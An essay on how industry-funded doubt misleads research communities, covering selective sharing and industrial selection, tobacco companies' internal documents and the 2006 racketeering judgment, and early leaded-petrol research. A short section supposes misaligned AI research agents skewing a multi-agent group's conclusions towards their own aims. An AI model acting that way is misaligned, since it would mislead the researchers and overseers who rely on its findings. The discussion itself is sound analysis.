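# How industry-funded doubt misleads scientific communities, and what it suggests about AI researchers

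## How scientists come to agree, and how an interested party can interfere

Industry-funded doubt is the practice of paying for, selecting and publicising research so that scientists, officials or the public stay unsure whether a product does harm. The best-known case is the American tobacco industry's campaign from the 1950s onwards, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Critics have made related charges against the makers of leaded petrol and the sugar industry. More recently, philosophers of science have built computer simulations of research communities, in which an interested party can lead honest, rational researchers to a false belief without faking any results. People now ask whether the same could happen with AI systems that do research.

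### How a research community settles a question

A *consensus* is broad agreement among the researchers competent to judge a question. It can form quickly when one good experiment leaves little to argue about, but that seldom happens with questions about health. Most smokers never get lung cancer, some non-smokers do, and a treatment that works may work only slightly more often than the one it replaces. Each study looks at a limited number of people, and some groups will do unusually well or badly by chance. So even careful studies of a real but modest effect come out both for and against it.

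In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers of science Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) base their account of the tobacco campaign on the fact that individual results on a difficult, probabilistic problem will support different positions. A person can expect to form reliable beliefs only from the largest possible sample of the community's results, and only if nobody has filtered it.

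In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong, then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. If each member is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 members is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99% of the time. This result depends on the judgements being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives an example in which nearly all of a group of investors have private information in favour of one car maker's shares. The first investor to act happens to have information pointing the other way, and buys the rival's shares. The second sees the purchase, trusts it over her own information and copies it. The third sees two purchases and does the same. Everyone ends up with the worse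 shares, although the group had enough information between them to avoid it.

Science has an advantage over a single vote because research continues after a mistake. *Self-correction* is the tendency of a research community to find and drop its own errors through criticism, replication (doing a study again to see whether the result holds) and new data. This process is weaker than outsiders tend to assume. *Peer review*, in which other experts check a paper before publication, misses many errors. In a trial that appears in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine major errors. Researchers also have little incentive to replicate someone else's study, because credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Those who need to publish often have reason to run small studies, which are the most likely to point the wrong way by chance. When self-correction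 does work, it is because honest mistakes differ in direction, with some laboratories erring upwards and others downwards, so the errors average out as results accumulate.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, against 50% for the old one, and 100 teams each try the new one on ten patients. Weatherall and colleagues use that success rate and study size in several of their simulations, and their appendix gives the formula for the spread of results. About 26 of the teams will see fewer than five successes, about 23 will see exactly five, and about 50 will see more, even if no team makes a mistake. Across all 1,000 patients, one should expect around 550 successes. If a single team had treated all 1,000, its chance of seeing fewer than 500 successes would have been less than one in a thousand.

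Suppose someone passes on only the 26 low results, in which the treatment succeeds about 35% of the time. Every figure is true, but a reader who sees nothing else will conclude that the new treatment is much worse than the old one. More research would not correct this mistake. With 10,000 teams instead of 100, the full record would put the success rate within a fraction of a percentage point of 55%, but the filtered record would contain about 2,600 studies and still show 35%.

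Careful reasoning doesn't help her much either, unless she suspects the filter. Suppose she starts out undecided between success rates of 55% and 45%, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a degree of belief. All 100 studies together would make her almost certain of 55%. The 26 low ones alone make her almost certain of 45%, at odds of several million to one. Her calculation is correct, but she has mistaken a selected sample for a fair one. If she knew how the 26 studies had reached her, she could discount them.

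The 100 teams produce *random error*, which falls on either side of the truth, so more data tends to cancel it. *Motivated error* comes from someone who wants others to believe a particular conclusion. It all falls on one side, so more data doesn't necessarily cancel it and may only make the mistake look better supported.

An interested party can also change its grounds for doubt to suit the evidence, which random error cannot do. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), a review of corporate influence on science by public-health researchers at the University of Bath, quotes earlier work by Egilman and Billings on how companies respond to evidence that a substance causes cancer. When the evidence comes from humans and the animal studies are negative, companies insist on animal studies. When the animal studies are positive and the human evidence is incomplete, they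 insist on human evidence. Either demand might be reasonable by itself, but together they show that the companies choose their standard of evidence to fit the conclusion they want.

Error can be one-sided without anyone intending it. Scientists often leave null results (studies that found no effect) unpublished, which biases the literature. A journalist who always quotes one study for and one against also skews the picture readers get. Statistically, these cases resemble the filtered 26 studies. But an interested party, unlike them, has a reason to find a way around whatever safeguard the community adopts next.

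### Four tactics, none of which needs fraud

Philosophers who model these situations call the interested party a *propagandist*, meaning one that wants people to believe a particular conclusion whatever the evidence shows. Four of its tactics matter most for explaining how honest people end up misled.

*Selective sharing* means passing on only those of other people's genuine results that favour one's preferred conclusion. Legg and colleagues describe how the American Plastics Council paid for a review of research on bisphenol A, a chemical in food cans. The review found no toxicity at low levels, but critics later objected that it covered only a minority of the available studies.

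In *biased production*, a propagandist runs honest studies but releases only those with the desired result. Paying for the data gives the propagandist control over what becomes public. Legg and colleagues also report that gambling companies have had scientists sign legal agreements waiving their right to publish.

In *industrial selection*, a subtler method, the propagandist funds researchers whose sincerely chosen methods already tend to give favourable results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) introduced the term, using the example of a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Some cardiologists judged the drugs by whether they steadied the heartbeat, which takes days or weeks to measure. Others wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Manufacturers funded the cardiologists who measured heartbeats, those researchers published prolifically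 and rose in the profession, and their method became the default. A large trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

*Industrial distraction* means funding accurate research that draws attention away from the cause that matters. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work established that asbestos causes lung cancer. This gave cigarette companies another real cause of lung cancer to point to. Weatherall and colleagues treat Hueper's case as a form of industrial selection, and the categories do overlap. It seems worth separating them, though, because a heartbeat study misleads about the drug it tests, while Hueper was right about asbestos.

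The tactics also reinforce one another. As Weatherall and colleagues point out, a company that funds researchers whose methods tend to produce favourable results increases the number of those results in the literature, and then has more of them to share selectively.

None of the four tactics puts false data into the record. A fraudulent scientist invents data or reports results he knows to be false, and somebody who repeats the study or asks for the records may catch him. With these tactics, an inspector could check every line of the 26 low studies and find nothing wrong, because the problem is that she never sees the other 74. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that fraud is unnecessary for misleading the public, and that it is riskier and often less effective than the quieter methods. Holman and Bruner add that in industrial selection the company need not corrupt anyone, since the cardiologists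 it paid already held the same views before they received the money.

In practice, companies do not necessarily stop at the quiet methods. Legg and colleagues catalogued what corporations do, without relying on a simulation. They reviewed 68 publications on eight sectors, including alcohol, gambling, fossil fuels and tobacco, and sorted the tactics into five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific ones. They found evidence of all 19 narrower strategies in the tobacco industry and ten in gambling, but caution that an industry may have used strategies for which they found no evidence.

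Three of the four tactics have their own entries in the catalogue: using "safe" research to distract from a product's harms, suppressing unfavourable findings, and distributing reprints of favourable papers. Industrial selection has no entry, and the closest is the recruitment and funding of trusted scientific voices. Perhaps this is because industrial selection leaves so little to document. A company that funds a competent researcher who already agrees with it has done nothing that looks irregular.

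Many of the other tactics are more aggressive, or aim to change how scientists interpret evidence instead of what evidence they see. Companies have sued for researchers' raw data, threatened scientists who wanted to publish, and hidden their role in studies. They have also tried to change what counts as proof. Tobacco companies promoted a rule to disregard any finding that an exposure less than doubled the risk of disease. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so the rule would have dismissed the evidence against it, however strong.

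The catalogue was compiled by looking for known cases of influence. Of its 68 sources, 27 came from experts' recommendations, and later sources were chosen to fill gaps in the list. This is a sensible way to learn which tactics exist and to confirm that they recur across industries, but it cannot show how common any tactic is or how often it works.

### Misleading the public and misleading scientists

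When people say that industry misleads science, they often mean one of two different things. The first is that a propagandist misleads the public and policymakers, who learn from scientists but gather no data themselves. If this succeeds, the scientists know the answer and everyone else remains in doubt. In Weatherall and colleagues' model of this situation, the propagandist never speaks to the scientists, who reach the truth, but the policymakers can become nearly certain of the opposite.

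The scientists themselves may also come to believe the wrong thing. Holman and Bruner describe this happening with the heartbeat drugs, when the consensus among cardiologists shifted towards a faulty measure of success. By one estimate they cite, the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands. The community eventually corrected itself through the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of 1989, in which industry-funded researchers took leading roles. One can dispute how clear an example this is, because conflicts of interest were present, as Holman and Bruner acknowledge. Their claim that selection mattered more than corruption is a judgement about the history, which they support with a simulation whose agents cannot be corrupted.

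An outsider can guard against a campaign aimed at the public by finding out what most experts think, because that is what the campaign tries to obscure. This doesn't help if the campaign has misled the experts themselves. A poll of cardiologists in the mid-1980s, for example, would have returned the mistaken view. A gap between expert and public opinion suggests that the public has been the target. There is no such gap when the experts are misled too, and their mistake may come to light only when somebody runs a different sort of study.

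Doctors fall somewhere in between. They have scientific training, but most of them learn about new research secondhand, through reviews, courses and company reprints. A tactic that doesn't influence research scientists may still influence the doctors who write prescriptions.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Laboratories have begun to give research to groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out extended tasks with little supervision. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes two examples, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which agents criticise one another's proposals while human experts oversee them. Some developers hope that such groups will correct their members' mistakes much as human scientists do. In the climate-research system in *CMIP-Forge* (2026), several AI models review each analysis in what its developers call a "self-correcting feedback loop". But their own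 evaluation found that when two reviewers made the same false criticism, the agent under review deferred to them and broke correct code. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that replication and reputation correct science only if the capacity for checking grows along with output, and that agents increase output without increasing that capacity. Both problems can arise even when every agent is doing its best. A harder case is a group in which a few agents are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Their errors would lean towards conclusions that served those aims, and it is an open question whether the other agents would correct them or come to agree with them.

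## Tobacco: what the companies' documents show

Tobacco is the best-documented case of industry-funded doubt, because lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to hand over internal documents. More than 47 million pages are now in public archives. The first research based on such documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Historians can compare what company scientists told their managers with what the companies told smokers in the same years.

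### The scare of 1952 and 1953

Surgeons had connected smoking with lung cancer well before most smokers heard about it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the link to a 1939 paper by Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, which an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* supported in 1950. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year researchers at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and several national newspapers reported the finding. Weatherall and colleagues point out that the mouse study gave an already worried public a direct link between a known by-product of smoking and a fatal disease.

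In December 1953 the presidents of five companies (American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds) met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to guide them. Much of what historians know about the campaign comes from a civil racketeering suit the American government filed against the industry in 1999. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for the companies' appeal, summarises the trial judge's findings and quotes the exhibits behind them.

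Hill & Knowlton immediately sought an understanding that no company would advertise its brand as less risky than the others. The firm joked in its planning memorandum that nobody would claim a special filter or extra length made a cigarette "less likely to cause you-know-what". This agreement probably mattered a good deal, because it closed off one of the few ways the market might have informed smokers. Each company had a reason to break the agreement, since worried smokers would have switched to a brand that looked safer, and any such advertisement would have told the public that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous.

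### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, a note in the industry archives, 14 companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated audience of 43 million.

The sponsors said they believed their products did not injure health. They then attributed four claims to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that recent research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that nobody had proved smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally to other aspects of modern life.

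At least the second claim was defensible in 1954, since the judge in the racketeering case later found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964. The companies' account of their own belief is harder to defend because, according to the Justice Department's brief, they had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

In the advertisement, the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) also promised that the industry would pay for research into "all phases" of tobacco use and health. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the work, advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. Smokers who believed this had a reason to wait, because if cigarettes were dangerous, the industry's own research would presumably find out and the companies would say so.

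### Where the research money went

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was less independent than the advertisement implied. Hill & Knowlton ran it from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In 1954 the companies put C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, in charge. His deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

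According to Oreskes and Conway, Little thought heredity largely determined who got cancer. This opinion suited the companies because, if some people inherit a susceptibility to cancer, and perhaps also a taste for tobacco, smokers could have more cancer without cigarettes causing it. Little could hold this view sincerely and still be useful to the companies, and his appointment looks much like industrial selection.

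In 1954, in one of its first acts, the committee sent a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet, the standard historical example of selective sharing, emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned unfavourable research.

The companies could also pay for new research, and much of the misleading effect came from their choice of topics. Oreskes and Conway describe a programme that R.J. Reynolds ran from 1979 to 1985, in which the physicist Frederick Seitz distributed $45 million for biomedical research. Some of the research was excellent, and one recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause certain brain diseases. Seitz told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2006 that the company had not wanted his programme to look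 at the health effects of smoking.

Cigarette companies had reasons to pay for good science, even on brain disease. The industry's public position was that scientists needed to do more research and that cancer and heart disease had many possible causes. Any sound study of another cause supported that position, as Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos did. Grants also gave the companies something to cite when critics accused them of neglecting health, and helped them build friendly relations with respected scientists who might later testify for them. Poor research would have been much less useful for these purposes.

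On smoking itself, companies were wary of what they might find. The appeals court that reviewed the racketeering case, in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), describes evidence that the manufacturers regarded research on second-hand smoke as sensitive, because no objective science supported their position and their own studies might produce unfavourable results. They created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund such studies with an appearance of independence, and they used a network of foreign and international bodies for the most sensitive work. A history from the European Environment Agency treats this as a repetition of what the industry had done about smoking in the 1950s. (Reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke differed sharply according to who paid their authors.)

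The companies also spent heavily on publicity, paying more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999 to the Tobacco Institute, their joint public relations body. The institute told its staff that it most wanted news stories that cast doubt on the theory that smoking caused disease, under headlines that emphasised controversy, contradiction and "other factors". The industry's research budget could support this publicity, since research on other causes of disease could supply the "other factors".

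### The lawyers' projects

Scientists on the committee's advisory board were supposed to guide its research. The Council had a separate stream of money for what it called "special projects". According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the evidence, the joint bodies funded these projects to produce favourable results and witnesses "specifically for use in litigation" and to support the industry's public statements.

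Lawyers were closely involved in choosing and supervising this work. Gladys Kessler's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the trial judgment in the racketeering case, discusses the special projects as joint research that executives and lawyers directed. It also covers grants to institutions and several "special accounts" that the lawyers controlled. Before the trial, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) proposed findings that described how reports on the special projects went to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' lawyers.

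Lawyers' control of research funding seems likely to have pushed research towards doubt, even where nobody interfered with a laboratory. Scientists who direct research programmes normally choose the studies that would best settle a question, but defence lawyers have a professional duty to their clients and want studies that would help in court. A result that leaves the question open is enough for the defence, because the person suing usually has to prove that smoking caused the illness.

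The lawyers' influence went beyond research. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces an old article on opinion within the industry. The article's writer called the attorneys "the final censor on industry efforts" and thought they were the reason the companies had held back many ideas from their public relations advisers. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's finding that the lawyers had paid scientific witnesses enormous fees, often hidden the witnesses' ties to the industry, carried out policies of destroying documents, and sheltered behind baseless claims of legal privilege.

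### What the companies knew and what they said

The strongest evidence against the industry comes from comparing its internal documents with its public statements. All the examples below appear in the Justice Department's brief.

| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens | 1956: R.J. Reynolds scientists isolate a "highly carcinogenic" compound from tobacco condensate and want such compounds removed from smoke | 1967: Philip Morris's general counsel says nobody has found any ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease |
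| Weight of the evidence | 1962: R.J. Reynolds scientists call the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | 1970: The Tobacco Institute advertises that, after 20 years of research, the question of smoking and health "is still a question" |
| Lung cancer | 1958: Philip Morris's research director writes that evidence is building up that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer | 1997: The head of Philip Morris's parent company says nobody has shown that smoking causes lung cancer |
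| Pregnancy | 1969: A senior Philip Morris scientist tells executives that a new study supports earlier findings that smokers have smaller babies, with lasting harm | 1990: A joint industry publication claims that findings on low birth weight are inconsistent |

In each pair, the public denial came well after the internal acknowledgement, by 39 years for lung cancer. This gap makes an innocent explanation much harder to defend. A company might fairly have said in 1954 that the science was unsettled, but its own scientists had undercut that position by 1962, and the denials continued for another 35 years.

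Some of the internal statements are more cautious than the table may suggest. The 1958 memorandum said that smoking "contributes" to lung cancer, and the evidence was still accumulating at the time. William Farone, who directed applied research at Philip Morris from 1977 to 1984, testified that he had never talked with a company scientist who said that smoking didn't cause disease. But he was a government witness, and his testimony concerns a later period, when few scientists anywhere would have denied it.

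The companies also wrote down why they wanted doubt. A senior Philip Morris executive explained that talk of contradictions and the need for more research would give smokers "a psychological crutch" and a reason to continue. The most famous example, "Doubt is our product", comes from a Brown & Williamson memorandum, whose writer added that doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Historians usually date the memorandum to 1969, although the Justice Department dated it to 1967 in its brief.

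The memorandum's writer was discussing the public, although people often quote it as if it described a plan to confuse scientists. The writer seems to have assumed that the facts were against the company. Persuading smokers that a question remained open was much easier than persuading the researchers studying it, because smokers who didn't want to quit needed only a reason to postpone it.

### The 2006 judgment

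Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months. The court took live testimony from 84 witnesses and written testimony from 162, and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Her opinion is more than 1,600 pages long, with 4,088 findings of fact. She concluded that the companies had maintained a racketeering enterprise and had defrauded smokers by falsely denying that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that second-hand smoke is harmful. She also found that they had falsely denied manipulating nicotine and marketing to young people, had misrepresented "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and had suppressed documents and research.

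She did not accept everything the government alleged. She found that it had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to use or market feasible designs that could have made cigarettes less hazardous. This gives some reason to think that she weighed the charges separately.

In 2009 the appeals court upheld most of the judgment, but it ordered the two trade organisations dismissed from the case and sent four points about the remedies back to the lower court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The companies faced little financial penalty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler imposed only minor sanctions because an earlier appeals ruling had limited the sanctions she could impose.

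The companies rejected the findings, arguing that their statements were opinions about a continuing scientific dispute and that nobody had alleged or found that any individual employee said something he believed to be false. The government answered that the judge could infer intent from the circumstances as a whole, and the appeals court largely upheld her finding of liability.

This disagreement affects what it means for a company to lie. Suppose a research director knows that smoking causes cancer and a press officer sincerely doubts it. If the company puts the press officer in front of the cameras, smokers hear a false statement from somebody who believes it. That doesn't make the company honest, since its managers chose the speaker.

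### What the campaign delayed

By Kessler's account, the evidence that smoking causes disease grew between 1953 and 1964, but there was no consensus until the Surgeon General's report in 1964. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians had published its own report in 1962. Researchers therefore reached the right answer about ten years after the Frank Statement, while the industry's campaign was fully under way. These dates don't show how much sooner they would have reached it without the campaign, because lung cancer takes decades to develop and researchers spent some of those ten years following large groups of smokers to see what happened to them.

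Doctors seem to have lagged behind the researchers. The historian Robert Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* (2012), notes that as late as 1960 only a third of American doctors accepted the case against cigarettes. Doctors were among those who had received the 1954 pamphlet, but many of them smoked, which gave them their own reasons to doubt. We therefore can't tell from this figure how much the pamphlet contributed.

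The government at first responded fairly quickly. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, and a ban on broadcast advertising took effect in 1971. But the warning was weak (smoking "may be hazardous"), and the same law stopped the states from requiring their own. Stronger measures, such as smoke-free workplaces, took decades. If the campaign delayed anything, it most likely delayed public belief and policy more than consensus among researchers.

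Historians who have studied the documents generally think the industry's strategy did cause delay. Oreskes and Conway argue that the industry adopted the strategy deliberately, and that it was part of the reason the public remained in doubt, as the industry had hoped. Proctor argues that the propaganda worked, relying partly on the companies' own secret measurements of its impact. Allan Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, emphasizes the role of universities. He argues that the industry produced a scientific controversy by creating conflicts of interest between companies and academics, and that the resulting uncertainty undercut public health efforts and regulation.

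In *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists think about evidence*, Stanton Glantz (2011) draws a stronger conclusion from Brandt's history. He believes the industry's publicists influenced how scientists judge what it takes to prove something. If he is right, the campaign did some damage inside science even though scientists reached a consensus on smoking. The 1964 report is consistent with this, because scientists could agree about cigarettes and still demand too much proof in the next dispute.

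The main objection is that change would have been slow anyway. Weatherall and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave large political contributions. Addiction would also have slowed change, since a smoker may accept every finding and still be unable to quit. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* also blames government, universities, foundations and health organisations for preferring endless research to action. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join the group planning a less hazardous cigarette because it assumed the companies wanted one.

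These other causes make the doubt campaign's effect hard to measure, but they do not show that it had none. Some of them worked through the doubt it created. Addicted smokers had the most use for a "psychological crutch," and legislators who took the industry's money could point to an open controversy when they voted against regulation. Culture and addiction might have delayed action by ten years without the campaign and by twenty with it. The objection succeeds only if the delay would have been just as long without the campaign, and I know of no evidence for that.

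No country had the same smoking habits and lobbying as the United States but no industry campaign to spread doubt, so Weatherall and colleagues used a simulation, which they could rerun without the propagandist.

### How far to trust the documents

Company documents are good evidence of intent because they were written at the time, for colleagues, and often against the company's interest. For example, a Philip Morris research director marked a 1966 report on lung damage as not to leave the room, so he was clearly not addressing outsiders. The companies also had every opportunity at trial to produce documents that put the damaging ones in a better light.

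The collection is incomplete, though. Kessler found that employees and lawyers had destroyed documents, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's history of the case, the court sanctioned Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence. Companies also withheld documents as legally privileged. The missing documents were probably more damaging on average than those that survived, so the gaps give little reason to doubt the findings on intent.

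Anyone who searches the 47 million surviving pages for incriminating sentences will find some, and can mislead by quoting them alone, much as the 1954 pamphlet misled by quoting only favourable studies. A single memorandum may record a proposal that managers ignored. The Brown & Williamson sentence about doubt would prove little by itself, but it carries weight because it matches forty years of advertisements, press releases and grants.

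The documents are much weaker evidence of the campaigns' effects. A public relations firm has reason to tell its client that a campaign is working, and an executive who approved the budget has reason to agree. The companies' surveys could show that people's opinions shifted after they saw a message, but not that Congress acted later than it would have otherwise. The $600 million does not prove that the Tobacco Institute changed public opinion either, because the companies could have thought the money well spent if it only helped them win lawsuits.

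## Lead: when one industry supplied most of the evidence

From the 1920s to the 1960s, the makers of leaded petrol paid for most American research on lead and health. Much of the money went to one laboratory, whose director was also medical director of the company that sold the lead additive. The petrol makers therefore had much less to dispute than the tobacco companies, which spent decades contesting other people's research.

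### How lead got into petrol

On 9 December 1921 researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a new fuel blend containing tetraethyl lead in a test engine. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, the engine immediately ran more quietly and produced more power. Tetraethyl lead stops "knock", the badly timed burning of fuel that limited the power of petrol engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl", and the label did not mention lead.

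Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a history based largely on government correspondence, describes how the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would linger over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who led the service, asked DuPont about the risk to the public, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

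General Motors expected people to distrust a private study, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do the research instead. The first contract, in 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed, which let Ethyl block the publication of government research on its own product.

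In late October 1924, five of the 49 people working at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Men had also died at the Dayton plant and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the deaths at the three plants at between 13 and 15, while Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17.

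The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau released preliminary findings that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, objected to the study's funding and to its experimental conditions, which he thought unsuited to the question. An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* took the other side, citing reports of "complete safety". Rosner and Markowitz found that Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, had written it while consulting for Ethyl.

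### The conference of 1925

New York City and several states had banned leaded petrol by the time the Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. Ethyl suspended sales that month. Industry representatives, one of whom called the additive an "apparent gift of God", argued that it saved fuel and that the country's industrial progress depended on it.

Robert Kehoe, a young University of Cincinnati doctor who advised the companies, made the most important argument. He promised that the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats this as the founding statement of a rule that governed American lead policy for about forty years, under which sales continued until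 those who alleged harm could prove it.

The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated 39 of the Bayway workers proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should be kept off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Some of his patients had excreted lead without showing symptoms, so he suspected that doctors were missing other cases. Henderson took a similar view, predicting that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

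Most of the public health experts disagreed with them, for defensible reasons. They had almost no evidence of harm to the public, they believed that oil was scarce, and the president of the American Public Health Association said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban. They could infer little about the streets from the factory deaths, since the workers had handled the concentrated additive and the public would be breathing lead from exhaust. The weakness in their reasoning was that city statistics could show only illnesses that doctors recognised as lead poisoning, and Henderson was predicting harm that doctors would not recognise.

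The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of seven independent scientists. The committee studied 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage workers who used or handled leaded petrol, 57 who did similar work with unleaded, and 61 from factories with known exposure to lead dust. After seven months it found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its use. Its members knew that such a short study could show little. They warned that with wider use, even the slight lead storage they had observed might lead to chronic disease, and they urged Congress to pay for further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members considered the study "half baked".

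Congress never paid for the follow-up studies. Kehoe argued that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry most concerned should pay for them, under Public Health Service supervision. The service agreed, and Kehoe did the studies. In 1928 he reported that he had found no evidence of a hazard. It's hard to fault the committee for its cautious verdict on the data it had. The worse mistake was to leave the follow-up to a company that stood to lose its business if the answer was unfavourable.

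### Kehoe's case for safety

The lead industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati. It financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also a director or president of several national bodies in occupational medicine. In a letter to the university's president, he described his laboratory as the only source of new information on standards for lead exposure. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of research on childhood lead poisoning, agrees that the industry, and Kehoe in particular, dominated American lead research after leaded petrol was introduced.

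His scientific case had three parts. The first was that lead occurs naturally in the body. Soil contains lead everywhere (Kehoe gave an average of about 16 parts per million near the surface), so plants take it up, animals eat the plants, and people have always eaten both. Around 1930 he tested this by travelling to a farming village on the Mexican plateau, far from factories and mines. He found lead in both the villagers and their food. He also sent for plants from remote jungles and found lead in those.

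The second part was that the body excretes the lead it takes in. Kehoe fed measured amounts of lead to healthy volunteers, collected what they excreted, and found that the two quantities eventually matched. If so, lead would not build up indefinitely in someone with a steady, ordinary exposure.

Third, he argued that harm begins only above a threshold. He reported never seeing lead poisoning in an untreated patient whose blood contained less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams when the illness began. The average American of the 1960s had about a third of that level. Factories that kept their workers below the threshold did stop seeing cases of poisoning, which probably saved lives.

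Much of this was correct. People do excrete lead, and the levels Kehoe studied do separate workers who collapse from workers who don't. But a balance between intake and excretion shows only that the amount of lead in the body has stopped rising. If intake increases, the amount settles at a higher level. Kehoe's experiments therefore couldn't show that the steady level was harmless. That claim depended on his threshold, which he had set by looking for recognisable lead poisoning.

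### Patterson and the contaminated controls

Kehoe's claim that ordinary lead levels were natural depended on comparisons with people who had no industrial exposure. His first comparison group was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same building or nearby. When critics pointed out that these men had probably absorbed lead too, he studied villagers in Mexico, who cooked and served food in lead-glazed pottery.

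Kehoe himself had noticed the pottery, analysed it and reported it. He maintained that well-used dishes gave up very little lead and that the villagers got more from soil on their food, as people always had. This might have been a reasonable reply, but his measurements weren't good enough to tell the difference, because the chemicals, instruments and air in laboratories of the time all contained lead, which got into the samples.

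Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he kept finding more lead in his samples than theory allowed. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where staff worked in gowns and masks, and concluded that industrial lead was practically everywhere.

In September 1965 he published his argument in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from the following month, sets out his two main kinds of evidence. One was chemical fingerprinting, which works because the proportions of lead isotopes differ between ore deposits. The lead in Los Angeles air, in San Diego petrol and in snow high on an isolated mountain in northern California had the same proportions, which differed from those in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric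 times.

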